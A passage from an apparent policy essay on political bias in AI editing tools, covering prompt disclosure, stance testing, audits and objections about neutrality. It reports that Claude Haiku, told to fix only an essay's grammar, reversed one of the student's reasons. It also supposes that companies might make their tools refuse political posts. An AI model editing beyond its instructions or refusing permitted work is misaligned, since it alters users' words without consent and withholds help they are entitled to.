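| Publish system prompts | Openly slanted instructions | Bias in the model and side effects of harmless-looking wording | Rivals can copy the prompts |
| Test stance before release | Average shifts and reversals on tested topics | Other topics and later changes to the tool | Collecting enough human posts from both sides |
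| Independent audits | Problems a company overlooks or conceals | Changes between audits | Money and the privacy of users' drafts |
| A choice of models | Dependence on one company's model | Biases that the models share | A more complicated product |

LinkedIn's Post Proofreader already shows tracked changes, but these help only writers who act on them, and writers in the British experiments seldom corrected an AI paragraph. Drafting tools have no original text to compare with, so they could instead highlight claims that the user didn't supply or, before drafting, ask how certain the user is.

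An instruction alone is not enough to limit a tool to proofreading. When researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar of a student's essay, it reversed one of the student's reasons. A platform could add ordinary software that rejects any edit beyond spelling, punctuation and word forms, which would stop the tool from deleting "might". Some users would then take their posts to an outside chatbot, whose edits the platform can't control.

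Publishing prompts takes little effort and has already proved useful. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace the pro-life lean to one guideline because X had published its template. Without it, they might have found the lean but not its source. Researchers benefit most, since ordinary readers are unlikely to run experiments on a template. The published prompt must also be the one in use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that disclosures can mislead if they depend on what a company chooses to report, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest the EU political advertising regulation as a better model than rules that only identify AI content.

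Testing before release is the most direct way to find directional bias. The company would repeat the experiment on Twitter posts with its finished tool and real instructions, measuring reversals and changes in extremity as well as the average shift. Asking the model for its opinions cannot replace this test, as the results on atheism showed.

Such tests need many posts but not much computing. If the changes in stance have a standard deviation of 0.20, estimating the average to within 0.01 takes about 1,540 edits of different posts. Covering all 212 political issues in *IssueBench* would take about 326,000 edits, roughly half as many requests as *IssueBench* ran on each model. Finding 1,540 human posts on each issue, with reliable labels for each side, would be much harder than running the edits. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt. If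 it found a problem, it could try a correction such as reranking, which removed about half of the added extremity in the British experiments.

A company that tests its own tool can choose topics where it expects the tool to do well, which is a reason to have independent audits too. Appel notes that generative AI is harder to audit than older social media algorithms because its output varies. Her lessons from social media include giving outside researchers lasting access to data, permission to publish and legal protection. A company's own oversight body may not satisfy critics. After Facebook set up its Oversight Board, a group of experts formed "The Real Facebook Oversight Board" to demand more independence.

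Letting users choose between AI models might do little to vary the bias, because models from different companies tend to lean the same way. Choice also doesn't help readers, who can't pick the model that edited someone else's post. If people chose models that shared their politics, both sides' posts might become more extreme. Choice would be more useful if each model came with published test results.

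Of these remedies, only testing and audits measure which way a tool leans. Tracked changes instead give writers control over their own words, and a platform could easily offer both.

### The dispute over neutrality

One objection to any such test is that people disagree about what counts as neutral. On abortion or gun control, a position that seems moderate to one person may seem extreme to another, and a regulator has no special authority to decide who is right.

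Editing tools can be judged against the author's own draft, whatever opinion it expresses, so nobody has to define a single "neutral point" like the one in the mathematical model. A tool that preserved stance perfectly would leave every opinion unchanged. People could still disagree about whether a livelier tone changes a text's stance, but that dispute would be about how to measure stance rather than about abortion.

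The objection is much stronger for tools that explain posts or draft them from only a topic, because there is no original stance to preserve. Giving each side the same number of supporting facts would mislead readers when the evidence is lopsided, as it is on whether the climate is changing. An auditor can check whether a tool applies the same standards to both sides, or whether one instruction changes the balance, as in the audit of Grok, but neither check determines how much support each side deserves.

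Another objection is that officials could use neutrality rules to control speech. The Missouri attorney general's complaint about how chatbots ranked Donald Trump makes this a realistic concern. Appel writes that social media companies have been accused of anti-conservative bias for about a decade and cites research that found no evidence of it, whereas several studies have found a left-leaning bias in language models. Politicians made similar accusations in both cases, so how strongly they accuse a company tells us little about whether the accusation is true.

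A law could reduce this danger by requiring companies to test their tools and publish the results, without dictating what they should be. Users, journalists and competitors could then draw their own conclusions. Some risk would remain, because whoever chooses the test topics influences which tools look biased. A company that feared embarrassing results might also make its tool refuse political posts. Public test sets and several independent auditors would at least prevent one official from deciding what counts as bias.

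Defenders of AI tools can point out that human editors and feed ranking tilt opinion too. A newspaper editor may sharpen a reader's letter, and a ranking algorithm may have more influence than any editing button because it determines whether people see a post at all. Some defenders of "nudges", subtle changes in how people encounter a choice, make a similar argument. They reason that a doctor has to describe an operation's risks in some way, so choosing the wording deliberately can't be manipulative.

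The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job off the train. This is a good reply to a company that slants its tool on purpose, but it is less effective against accidental bias, which resembles the bumping. Still, a company that has measured a bias can try to reduce it, just as a passenger who notices that his rucksack keeps hitting people can take it off.

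An AI editing tool also differs from a human editor in that it can apply the same tendency to millions of posts, each of which appears under its user's name. Newspapers employ many editors, whose preferences partly cancel out, and readers usually know which newspaper they are reading. These differences are a reason to test AI tools even though nobody tests every editor. Scale is also a reason to include feed ranking, which applies one company's choices to millions of people.
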